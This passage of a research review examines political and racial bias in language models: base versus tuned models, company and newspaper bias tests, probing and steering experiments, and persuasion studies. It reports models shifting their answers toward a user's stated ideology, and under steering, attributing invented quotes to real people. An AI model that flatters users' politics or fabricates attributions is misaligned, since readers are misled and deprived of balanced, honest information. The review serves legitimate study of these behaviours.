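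The language models were unreliable classifiers too. GPT-3.5 correctly classified only 59.8% of a set of human-written articles as left-wing, centrist or right-wing. Llama 2 Chat tended to label articles from every source right-wing, most often its own.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) also compared base and tuned models, but by their vocabulary. Rozado collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans do, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans use much more, such as "balanced budget". He then asked models for policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and checked whether their use of these phrases was closer to the Democrats' or the Republicans'. The method works reasonably well on news outlets, where its results had a correlation of 0.80 with independent ratings of the bias of 48 outlets.

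All the tuned models were closer to the Democrats, as were the base models, though much less so. The same pattern held for positions in the policy recommendations and for the models' sentiment towards 290 public figures. Rozado warns that base models often write incoherently, which could make their lean look milder than it is. Democratic phrases may also be more common in everyday English, in which case any model that writes ordinary prose would look somewhat Democratic.

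Neither study found political content moving from explicit stance into framing. In Rozado's results, the explicit positions in the recommendations leaned further left after tuning, as did the vocabulary. Trhlik and Stenetorp's classifiers scored whole articles, so they couldn't separate stance from framing. Both sets of results fit a lean that was already present in the base models and either grew during post-training or became easier to measure once the models wrote coherently.

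### Overt and covert racial bias

The closest precedent for content moving into style and framing comes from research on race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared the statements language models generate about African Americans with the judgments they generate about speakers of African American English when the prompt doesn't mention race.

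The researchers adapted the matched guise technique from linguistics. They gave a model a sentence such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or the same sentence in standard English with "I am". They then asked what the speaker tends to be like and compared the probabilities the model gave to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy" after each version. Because the two sentences mean the same thing, a difference must come from the dialect. To measure overt stereotypes, they asked the model about African Americans directly.

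They then compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which it trained with RLHF. The table shows how favorable the most strongly associated adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt, about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Covert, about speakers of the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 | No |

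After training with human feedback, the overt stereotypes became much more positive while the covert ones stayed about as negative as before, so the gap between them widened. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know about overt racism and train against it, while common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. They sometimes also write that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. Their own comparison doesn't support this, because the strength of the covert stereotypes didn't change significantly either (0.153 before and 0.187 after).

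The dialect result fits the idea that tuning moves content rather than removing it better than any of the political results do, since one measure improved while the other did not. But GPT-3.5 is a successor to GPT-3, not the same model after tuning, so RLHF may not be the only relevant difference. Covert dialect prejudice is also not a kind of framing, because it affects how a model judges people, including whether it would convict a defendant in a hypothetical trial, rather than how it presents an issue.

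Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Aligned but Blind* by comparing the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B. In the explicit test, they asked whether the model agreed with statements linking black people to guilt, weapons or negative traits. In the implicit test, the model had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

| Test | Base | Tuned | Score without bias |
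|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Here the covert measure got worse as the overt one improved. Sun and colleagues think that the tuned model avoids bias only when it recognizes that a prompt is about race. When they replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model's implicit score fell to 38.5%, below the unbiased level. When they stated in the prompt that the words were colors, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, they found that the tuned version represented the ambiguous words mainly as colors, while the base version represented them about equally as colors and races. Replacing the tuned model's activations for these words with ones from a prompt about race lowered its implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%.

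These results could have a less alarming explanation. If the tuned model treats "black" as a color, its answers may partly reflect the old association of darkness with evil rather than a judgment about people. The base model's scores of 49.6% and 64.1% are also not far from random, so some of the change may come from the tuned model following the task more reliably. The political questionnaires had the same problem.

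Sun and colleagues' explanation suggests that political slant should be strongest where a tuned model doesn't recognize a subject as political, because the model wouldn't adopt its neutral manner there. The news articles in Trhlik and Stenetorp's study suggest the opposite. According to their trained classifiers, when the prompt asked for ordinary news, the articles on politics shifted furthest left, well beyond those on religion, business or sports. The differences between subjects were much less distinct when language models judged the articles.

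## Tests of deployed chatbots and their effect on readers

The companies behind the main chatbots now test their models for political bias, and at least one trains its models to avoid showing a political leaning. The companies' published scores suggest little bias, but some independent tests of their models find more. Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of bias. None of these tests includes a base model, so although they show what readers get from a chatbot, they can't show what post-training changed.

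### What OpenAI tests for

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides political bias into five kinds of behavior. The last column of the table relates them to stance and framing.

| OpenAI's category | What the model does | Stance or framing |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismisses the user's view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes | Framing |
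| User escalation | Repeats and amplifies the slant of the question | Both |
| Personal political expression | Presents a political opinion as its own | Stance |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasizes one side where several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for just one | Framing |
| Political refusals | Declines a political question without a valid reason | Neither |

The test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each. On immigration, the most liberal wording asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", the neutral one asks what role the border plays, and the most conservative one says the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased).

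OpenAI found little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions made answers less objective than charged conservative ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The remaining bias mostly took the form of personal opinions, uneven coverage and escalation, so by OpenAI's account some of it is framing.

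OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most of those responses presumably had nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touch on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar, OpenAI's estimate means that fewer than 0.2% of political responses showed signs of bias. That is still very low, so including non-political responses in the total can't explain why other tests find so much more bias.

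### What Anthropic tests for

Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit written character traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This discourages a recognizable political identity, which goes further than rewarding a balanced manner in general.

The company's November 2025 test uses paired prompts, meaning the same request made from two opposing political perspectives. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

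- Even-handedness: whether both requests get equally helpful answers, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side.
- Refusals: whether the model declines to help.

Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The scores aren't fully comparable because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and Anthropic says system prompts can noticeably affect the result. The choice of grader seems to matter less. As graders, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% among human graders in a similar Anthropic exercise.

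In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its newer models Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scored 99% on this scale, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run by AI, also ran its own test, in which Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gave even-handed answers to between 34 and 36 of 36 pairs of prompts, depending on the judge. Such a small test can't confirm a rate of 99%, because even a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

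A model can score 99% even if its individual answers are one-sided, because it can pass by arguing equally hard for each side, with no caveats in either answer. In the 2025 test, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model, but in only 46% of its answers.

The score also doesn't establish whether the framing is neutral. Anthropic's 2025 test compares depth, engagement and evidence, which are fairly coarse properties, and Anthropic notes that models are less likely to pass when a test compares more features. Every leading model scored below 50% on Phan and colleagues' stricter comparison of tone and emphasis. Anthropic's test also focused on US politics and single answers to short prompts. Most of its prompts already favor a side, so its results are little evidence of which arguments a model chooses when the question is neutral.

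### Short answers to direct questions

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
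| Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers, and Claude in the other 57%. GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab markets as a conservative model, gave left-leaning answers far more often than right-leaning ones. If the newspaper asked 30 questions, which would fit all of these percentages, each answer would account for about 3 percentage points. Claude and Grok would then differ by a single answer, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini would still be very far apart.

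The models had to answer in 30 words or fewer, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. In Lake and colleagues' study, the Llama 2 base model averaged more than 30 words per answer, and its chat version averaged more than 300. The limit left no room for the long overview that tuned models usually write, though Gemini's result shows that a balanced answer was still possible.

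A short word limit could also turn framing into stance. Suppose a model's normal overview gives three progressive arguments, then two conservative ones. A grader would probably call it balanced at 400 words. With a limit of 30 words, perhaps only the first argument fits, and the same model gives a left-leaning answer. The order of the arguments was already slanted, but that was easy to overlook in the longer answer. Repeating the questions with limits of 30, 100 and 400 words would show whether this happens.

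Claude's result makes this explanation plausible. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 substantially more likely than its predecessor to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions, yet Opus 4.8 left out the right-leaning side in 43% of answers in the newspaper's test. The newspaper didn't test its predecessor, so Opus 4.8 may have improved on that test too.

An answer with only left-leaning arguments isn't always a fault. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, which again raises the problem of false balance. But that can't explain why GPT-5.5 also took the left-leaning side on taxing the wealthy and single-payer healthcare. Gemini's answers included arguments for both sides nearly every time, so it's unlikely that the questions had no reasonable conservative case.

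### Writing tasks in the Swedish election

People often ask chatbots to write something rather than to give their views. IssueBench, a benchmark by Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), measures bias in this writing. It inserts political issues into 3,916 templates taken from real user requests, such as "Write an opinion piece on X". Applied to the United States, it placed every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

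In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from popular Swedish voter guides, with Swedish translations of 77 of the templates. Each combination had three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. This made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 for the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled each response on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals.

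The table covers the neutral prompts. It counts a proposal if at least half of a model's texts about it received the same label.

| Model | Proposals with mostly neutral texts | Proposals with mostly "only pro" texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 |

No model mostly opposed or mostly refused any of the 107 proposals. The wording of the prompts explains this better than strong approval of all kinds of Swedish policy ideas. In the neutral condition, one prompt asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that argued for the euro was following instructions.

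Bruinsma and colleagues score a model's position on a proposal from −2 (against) to 2 (for). The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative demand. Because these models wrote supportively about proposals from opposite sides of the debate, their scores can't simply be read as views on gender.

Unlike the other models, Grok opposed the progressive proposal (−0.46) and strongly supported the conservative one (+1.92), so it wasn't simply agreeing with whatever the prompt proposed. It also supported deporting dual citizens and banning the burqa in public more strongly than the other models did. In the *Washington Post* test, it took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, though it leaned left more often overall. The two tests used different languages and tasks, and both suggest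 that Grok 4.3 leans conservative on gender.

### Why closeness to a party can mislead

The Swedish study also compares the models with the eight parties in parliament. Each party has a position of −2, −1, 1 or 2 on 97 of the proposals, and the distance between a model and a party is the average gap between their positions. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, with distances between 1.45 and 1.52, although Grok was almost as close to the center-right Moderates.

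This measure has an odd property. As long as a model's score on each proposal lies between −1 and 1, the distance works out as:

distance = average strength of the party's positions − average of (model's score × party's direction)

Strength is 1 or 2, and direction is +1 if the party supports the proposal and −1 if it opposes it. A model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 on every proposal, so the second term would be zero. It would then appear closest to the party that most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over "completely agree" or "completely disagree", even though it had taken no position.

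After Bruinsma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another, and they don't claim that any model favors the Social Democrats. But Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the models as near the middle of Swedish politics. A middle position may just mean that a model's support for left-wing and right-wing proposals canceled out, or that it wrote balanced texts. GPT must be fairly close to the second case, because it wrote neutral texts about most proposals.

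The labels need checking as well. The researchers have prepared 540 texts for two people to code independently, but they haven't finished that work.

### Why the tests disagree

OpenAI's models look very different depending on the test.

| Test | Request | What counts against a model | Result for an OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Questions with five political slants | Opinions, uneven coverage, escalation, dismissiveness, refusals | GPT-5 about 30% less biased than earlier models |
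| Anthropic | Matched requests from opposing sides | Unequal help | GPT-5 even-handed in 89% of pairs |
| *Washington Post* | Direct questions, 30-word limit | Arguments from one side only | GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Writing tasks in Swedish | No direct penalty; labels texts as for, against or neutral | GPT mostly neutral on 77 of 107 proposals |

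The last two rows seem to contradict each other, since GPT was the most one-sided model in one test and the most balanced in the other. The tests may have used different versions of GPT, since the Swedish study used the one OpenAI calls GPT Chat Latest. The tests also differed in language and issues. My best guess is that length explains most of the gap. The Swedish study allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens, enough for several hundred words, so GPT could write its usual overview.

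The prompts also differ in whether they assign the model a side. "Write an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro" does, while "Should the US have a death penalty?" does not. In the Swedish study, models took the requested side in 83% to 93% of texts when the prompt called a proposal a good idea, and in at least 97% when it called the proposal a bad one. Tests that assign a side mostly measure how readily a model helps, as do Anthropic's pairs.

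How partisan a model looks depends partly on the country used for the comparison. Any tilt puts a model nearer to one party when there are only two, but the same tilt can place it between several when there are eight. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the models also look more central in Sweden because its politics are generally further left than those of the United States.

These differences make a single bias score for a chatbot close to meaningless. Users make different kinds of requests, and a company testing one kind can truthfully report that its model helps both sides equally, while a newspaper testing another finds that the same model usually argues for the left.

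### When the user's politics show

In the *Washington Post* and Swedish tests, the models had no information about the person asking. Real users often reveal their politics through their choice of words, and some state them outright. *Framing the Narrative* tested whether models respond by moving towards the user's side, which it calls ideological mimicry.

The POLI-SHIFT dataset covers ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. It uses questions from national election surveys and varies the political signals in three ways. Ten models answered in both multiple-choice and free-text form.

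| What changed | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants" | The model switched sides in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones |
| Premise | Immigration strains public services, or it helps the economy grow | Answers differed by 1.14 points on average on a five-point scale |
| User's biography | The user is liberal, or the user is conservative | Every model with enough usable answers moved towards the user's side |

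Closed models shifted less than open-weight models, which anyone can download, such as Llama, but they moved in the same direction. Users' stated ideology affected the models much more than hints about their race, gender, age or education.

The premise result is the hardest to interpret. A model that agrees that immigration strains public services and also agrees that it helps the economy hasn't contradicted itself, because both can be true. The terminology result is better evidence of mimicry, since the policy question stays the same. But the two terms aren't perfect synonyms, as the researchers acknowledge, because a label can imply something about the people it describes.

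*Framing the Narrative* cites other work with similar results. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found that scores on political tests shift with the stated identity of the person asking, and Soares and colleagues (2026) found that models in a Brazilian setting moved towards the user's declared side.

A test that reports averages can miss mimicry. If a model moves half a point left for liberals and half a point right for conservatives, its average lean is zero, although neither group gets a neutral answer. OpenAI's test is more likely to detect mimicry because it scores escalating the user's slant as bias.

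Post-training may contribute to this behavior. *Framing the Narrative* doesn't isolate the cause, but it cites Wei and colleagues (2024), who found that instruction tuning made models more likely to agree with users on subjective matters, including political questions where the prompt gave the user's ideology. If that result holds for current models, the political views a tuned model expresses may depend partly on the user's views, while those of a base model depend on the kind of author the prompt suggests. Partisan content would then be missing from tests that use anonymous, neutrally worded questions, and reappear when users reveal their political leanings.

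### Whether the slant changes readers' minds

In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues tested whether a slant in a chatbot's answers affects what people believe. They had 935 registered US voters each discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

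That is a large change for one short conversation, but it depends on few people. A voter who switches from Trump to Biden changes the margin by two votes, so it would take only about 18 direct switches out of 935, or about 36 changes if they came from undecided voters. The figure compares the same people before and after the conversation, so it isn't enough alone to separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of spending several minutes thinking about the candidates.

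In a preregistered experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, participants moved 3.5 points overall towards the position of the chatbot they talked to. When the researchers had instructed the model to argue for a side, the effect was more than 10 points. Without such instructions, they detected no effect. The overall shift therefore seems to come mainly from conversations with the instructed models.

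The two studies differ in design, so their results don't flatly contradict each other. Potter and colleagues measured a choice between two candidates, used models from 2024 and let participants discuss the candidates directly. Aldahoul and colleagues tested later and separated a model's default behavior from deliberate advocacy, which makes their experiment the better guide to what an ordinary chatbot does. Their results give good reason to doubt that a single conversation with an unsteered model is anywhere near as persuasive as one with a model told to argue.

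Whether it rules out a small effect depends on the size of the experiment. As an illustration, suppose that researchers compare two groups of 1,000 people and that half of each group would support a policy without any intervention. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.5 · 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 · 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times as large, or 6.3 points. Detecting a 1-point effect with the same probability would take about 39,000 people per group. Asking for people's opinions beforehand and adjusting for them reduces both the detectable effect and the number of people needed, often considerably. An effect of a point or less is still easy to miss, though across millions of readers it could matter in a close election.

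A single conversation is also a poor imitation of regular use. If a chatbot consistently puts one side's arguments first, a user who consults it every week for a year gets the same tilt on dozens of subjects. The effects might add up or fade between conversations, and researchers can't tell which from a single session. A single session also leaves out the history that a chatbot may keep about its user. The Chalmers researchers say they want to study this next.

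The null result has a more basic problem as evidence about framing. The experiment compared what people believed after conversations, and an unsteered model may have given many of them answers with little slant of any kind. The absence of an effect could mean that slanted framing doesn't persuade, or that the answers contained little of it. Framing may also change which considerations people think are important before it changes their position, and a question about support for a policy could miss that change.

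Framing can also influence people when they write with an AI assistant. Bruinsma and colleagues cite experiments by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) and Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) in which opinionated writing assistants shifted users' attitudes, and they note that users don't always recognize the influence. But those assistants were designed to promote an opinion, so they are closer to Aldahoul and colleagues' steered chatbots than to a default chatbot with a mild political slant.

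A direct test would keep the facts and the explicit stance the same and vary only the framing. Researchers could write two versions of a balanced overview. One would open with the progressive case and credit its experts, and the other would do the same for the conservative case. They would randomly assign readers to one version over several weeks, then measure what readers support and which arguments they remember.

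Little-known contests would be a good setting for testing how a chatbot's slant affects voters, because voters have fewer other sources to correct it. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) also reports that users were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. Requests for whom or what to vote for were rare, though, appearing in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in Anthropic's one-week sample from before the election.

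## How models represent political perspective, and what it means for that to survive training

A chatbot's answers can't show whether the model still contains partisan information that it doesn't express. Researchers can look for that information directly in open models, because they can read the activations and change them while the model writes.

### Probes, steering and ablation

A linear probe turns an activation h into one score by multiplying each of its numbers by a weight and adding up the results:

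s = h · w

The list of weights, w, defines a direction in the model's activation space. Researchers find w by collecting activations for texts with known labels, such as tweets by Republicans and Democrats, and fitting it so that the scores separate the two groups as well as possible.

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and a probe had learned w = (0.8, −0.6), with scores above zero counting as Republican.

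| | Republican tweet | Democratic tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Score | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Activation after steering by 2w | (4.6, −0.2) | (2.6, 1.8) |
| Score | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Activation after ablation | (1.56, 2.08) | (1.8, 2.4) |
| Score | 0 | 0 |

Steering adds a multiple of the direction w to the activation h, giving h + αw. With α = 2, the Democratic tweet gets a Republican score. Ablation removes the part of h that lies along w, giving h − (h · w)w when w has length 1. Both tweets then score zero, so this probe can't tell them apart. But their activations still differ, and a probe along another direction might separate them.

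A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers train the probe, and no part of the model has to use the direction the probe finds. Activations carry plenty of information about the preceding text that has no effect on the next word the model predicts.

Steering tests whether later layers respond to the direction, and ablation tests whether the model's normal output depends on it. The results can differ because strong enough steering may produce text that the model would never write otherwise.

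### Lawmakers' ideology in three tuned models

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a political direction in Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna 7B. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians (the president and members of Congress from 2019 to 2021). The prompt contained the politician's name and little else. They then tried to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists compute from voting records on a scale from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative).

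They trained a separate linear probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of these heads. In each model, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores of politicians left out of its training. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than the linear ones, which supports the idea that the models represent ideology along a line.

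Much of the 0.85 could come from party membership alone. If the parties are equal in size and don't overlap on the scale, a probe that got everyone's party right but ordered the members of each party at random would reach 0.75. Reaching 0.85 would take a rank correlation of about 0.4 within each party. The probes therefore seem to distinguish moderates from hardliners, but only roughly.

The same probes also predicted the slant of news outlets, which they weren't trained to do. When Kim and colleagues prompted the models to write as 400 outlets, the probes' predictions correlated with independent slant ratings at 0.72 to 0.80. The probes had evidently picked up more than memorized voting scores.

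In the steering test, the models wrote statements on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control, while the researchers pushed the most predictive attention heads left or right. GPT-4o rated the political slant of the statements, after its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people from across the political spectrum. The correlation between the push and the slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. Each statement had to begin "Regarding [the issue], I believe that", which forced the model to give an opinion, so the test doesn't show what the same push would do to a balanced overview.

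Steering in the early to middle layers worked, but steering from the middle layers to the last had almost no effect.

The probe scores also changed word by word with the text. In an essay on abortion by the tuned Mistral, the score was liberal while the essay presented the pro-choice case and conservative while it presented the pro-life case. A partisan score at a given word may therefore reflect the view the model is describing rather than any leaning of its own.

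### Congressional tweets in Llama 3.1 8B

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used a separate probe at each layer of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish Republican tweets from Democratic ones. The data were 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023. The metric is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

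| Layers | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 and later | 0.92–0.945 |

When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam concludes that the model encodes much more partisan information than its answers show, and uses the rest implicitly through framing, tone and choice of sources.

The first half of that conclusion is sound, although the two figures aren't on the same scale. At layer 18, the two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff halfway between the averages would classify about 83% of tweets correctly. The fair comparison is roughly 83% against 64%, though the probe also had the advantage of being trained on labeled tweets. The claim about framing and tone needs evidence that a probe can't provide.

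A simpler method, which uses the difference between the average Republican and average Democratic activations as the direction, did much worse, with an AUC of only 0.715 at layer 18. Tam takes this as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions.

That may be right, but the gap doesn't establish it. Suppose again that each activation consists of two numbers, and that the parties' averages differ by 2 on each. Within a party, the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 10, perhaps because the second mostly tracks the topic. The difference of means weights both numbers equally, so the unrelated noise in the second holds its AUC to about 0.61. A trained probe relies mostly on the first number and reaches about 0.92. A single direction can therefore separate the parties well even when the difference of means does not.

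To see what the partisan direction consists of, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of up to 64 features from a dictionary of 32,768. Of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party, five had recognizable political content. One of these responded to talk of voting rights, and its 30 strongest examples were all Democratic. Another of the ten responded to heated rhetoric from either party, so even a feature that helps predict party may not represent one side's politics.

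### Three effects of steering

Tam then steered the model at layer 18 on 150 prompts about contested issues, by 15% to 30% of the activation's length. Three kinds of change recurred:

- **Stance.** Steered left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with a promise of "comprehensive health insurance coverage" for everyone. Steered right, it called the plan "a nightmare for taxpayers".
- **Register.** The model argued against repealing Obamacare in both directions, but it quoted a Democratic senator when steered left and cited medical associations when steered right.
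- **Invented sources.** The model attributed made-up statements to real people and organizations, usually ones that fit the side it was steered towards.

Steering also changed some answers that took no position. Asked what the American Dream means today, the model discussed a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates on racism when steered left, and an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour*, a conservative podcast, when steered right. Advice on which car to buy hardly changed. The partisan direction can therefore affect a text's framing, including whom it cites, as well as its stance. These examples don't show whether it does so without steering.

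Tam calls the changes systematic and predictable but describes them through examples, without counting how often each occurred. Some of the examples contradict the direction of steering. When steered left, the model had Barack Obama call adding justices to the Supreme Court a "grave threat" to democracy, a position more typical of Republicans, and when steered right, it defended a larger Court as constitutional.

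Other experiments suggest that the effect of steering depends on the task. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) steered the same tuned Llama to the right on questions that each had a liberal and a conservative answer. Stronger steering mostly increased refusals rather than conservative answers, while Gemma 2 9B switched from liberal to conservative answers with few refusals.

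Kabir and colleagues attribute Llama's refusals to a lack of political concepts, because they found far fewer political features in it than in Gemma. But they searched the tuned Llama with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base version, which could have missed features that tuning had altered. Their steering experiment also didn't include a base model, so they can't tell whether tuning caused the refusals.

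Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, reused the probing method of Kim and colleagues and found that steering changed how models judged the bias of other people's statements more than it changed how they voted when playing a liberal or a conservative. When Zhang steered Llama 2 right, it judged more statements to be liberal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect reversed depending on how many attention heads Zhang steered. A steering direction that changes one kind of output therefore may not control a model's politics in general.

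### What remained after ablation

In Tam's experiment, ablating the partisan direction only sometimes produced neutral text, which suggests that the direction is not the source of all partisan content. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain description of a senator from Vermont, and its answer on a higher minimum wage gave both benefits and costs. But it still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care" and repealing Obamacare "a public health crisis".

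Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true:

- The model has a general lean that isn't confined to one direction.
- Partisanship occupies several dimensions, and ablation removed only one.
- Later layers rebuilt the partisan information after its removal at layer 18.

Another possibility is that a score of zero isn't neutral. Suppose Democratic tweets average 1 along the direction and Republican tweets average 3. Setting every score to zero would then make each activation more Democratic than the average Democratic tweet's. Setting every score to the midpoint, 2, would avoid this problem.

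The published examples also leave out what the model wrote without intervention. In Tam's comparison of the base and tuned Llama, the same tuned model described Medicare for All neutrally, so the ablated answer is more partisan than an ordinary one. The prompt format may explain the difference. Several continuations read like news articles, one with an invented byline, and a tuned model might produce such text from a prompt without chat markers. Until someone runs both experiments in the same format, the steering results are weak evidence of how the model behaves as an assistant.

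### One axis or several

The views of members of Congress cluster by party. A Republican who wants lower taxes usually also wants stricter immigration rules, so a direction learned from party labels can mix several concepts, along with habits such as attacking the sitting president.

In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these concepts. They had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about news events on four dimensions, and learned a direction for each dimension in eight open models.

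| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Global | National |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Social | Progress | Tradition |

In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality and civil authority had a correlation of 0.85, although the first counts as left and the second as right. In a late layer the correlation was −0.17. The method used here takes the largest source of variation among the statements as the direction. In early layers that variation may not be political, so the 0.85 could partly reflect shared wording.

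The practical test is more convincing. A probe trained on a single left-right axis was accurate on statements like its training data but less accurate on statements from other sources, while the separate probes stayed accurate. A single-axis probe might therefore fail on a tuned model because the new text combines the concepts differently, even if the model's representation of each concept is intact.

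Hu and colleagues also found a case where the last layers overrode steering. They gave Mistral 7B a statement in favor of taxing the rich and steered the model to the right politically. In the middle layers, the most likely next word became "negative". In the last two layers, it changed to the beginning of "subjective", which would lead to an answer that declines to judge. They describe this as a gap between the model's intention and its output. A more cautious reading is that the later layers also help determine the next word, and that an intermediate layer's best guess isn't a hidden opinion. The researchers tested no base version, so the override could have come from pretraining or later tuning.

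### Four tests of survival

The claim that a representation "survives" post-training can mean at least four things, and testing each one requires measuring both the base and the tuned model.

| Test | What researchers do | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Train a new probe on each model | The information is still available |
| Direction | Apply the base model's probe to the tuned model, or compare the two directions | The information lies where it did before |
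| Activity | Measure the direction or its features on ordinary prompts | The information still appears in normal use |
| Effect | Steer or ablate both models by the same amount | The information still changes the text |

Decoding is the easiest test to pass, because a probe trained on the tuned model can succeed as long as some direction still separates the two groups, even if it differs from the direction that separated them before tuning.

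For the direction test, researchers often use cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. A similarity of 0.2 is therefore far above chance, but the two directions still have little in common. Using different methods to find the direction before and after tuning could also create the appearance of a change where there was none. In Tam's data, a trained probe and a difference of means performed very differently on the same model.

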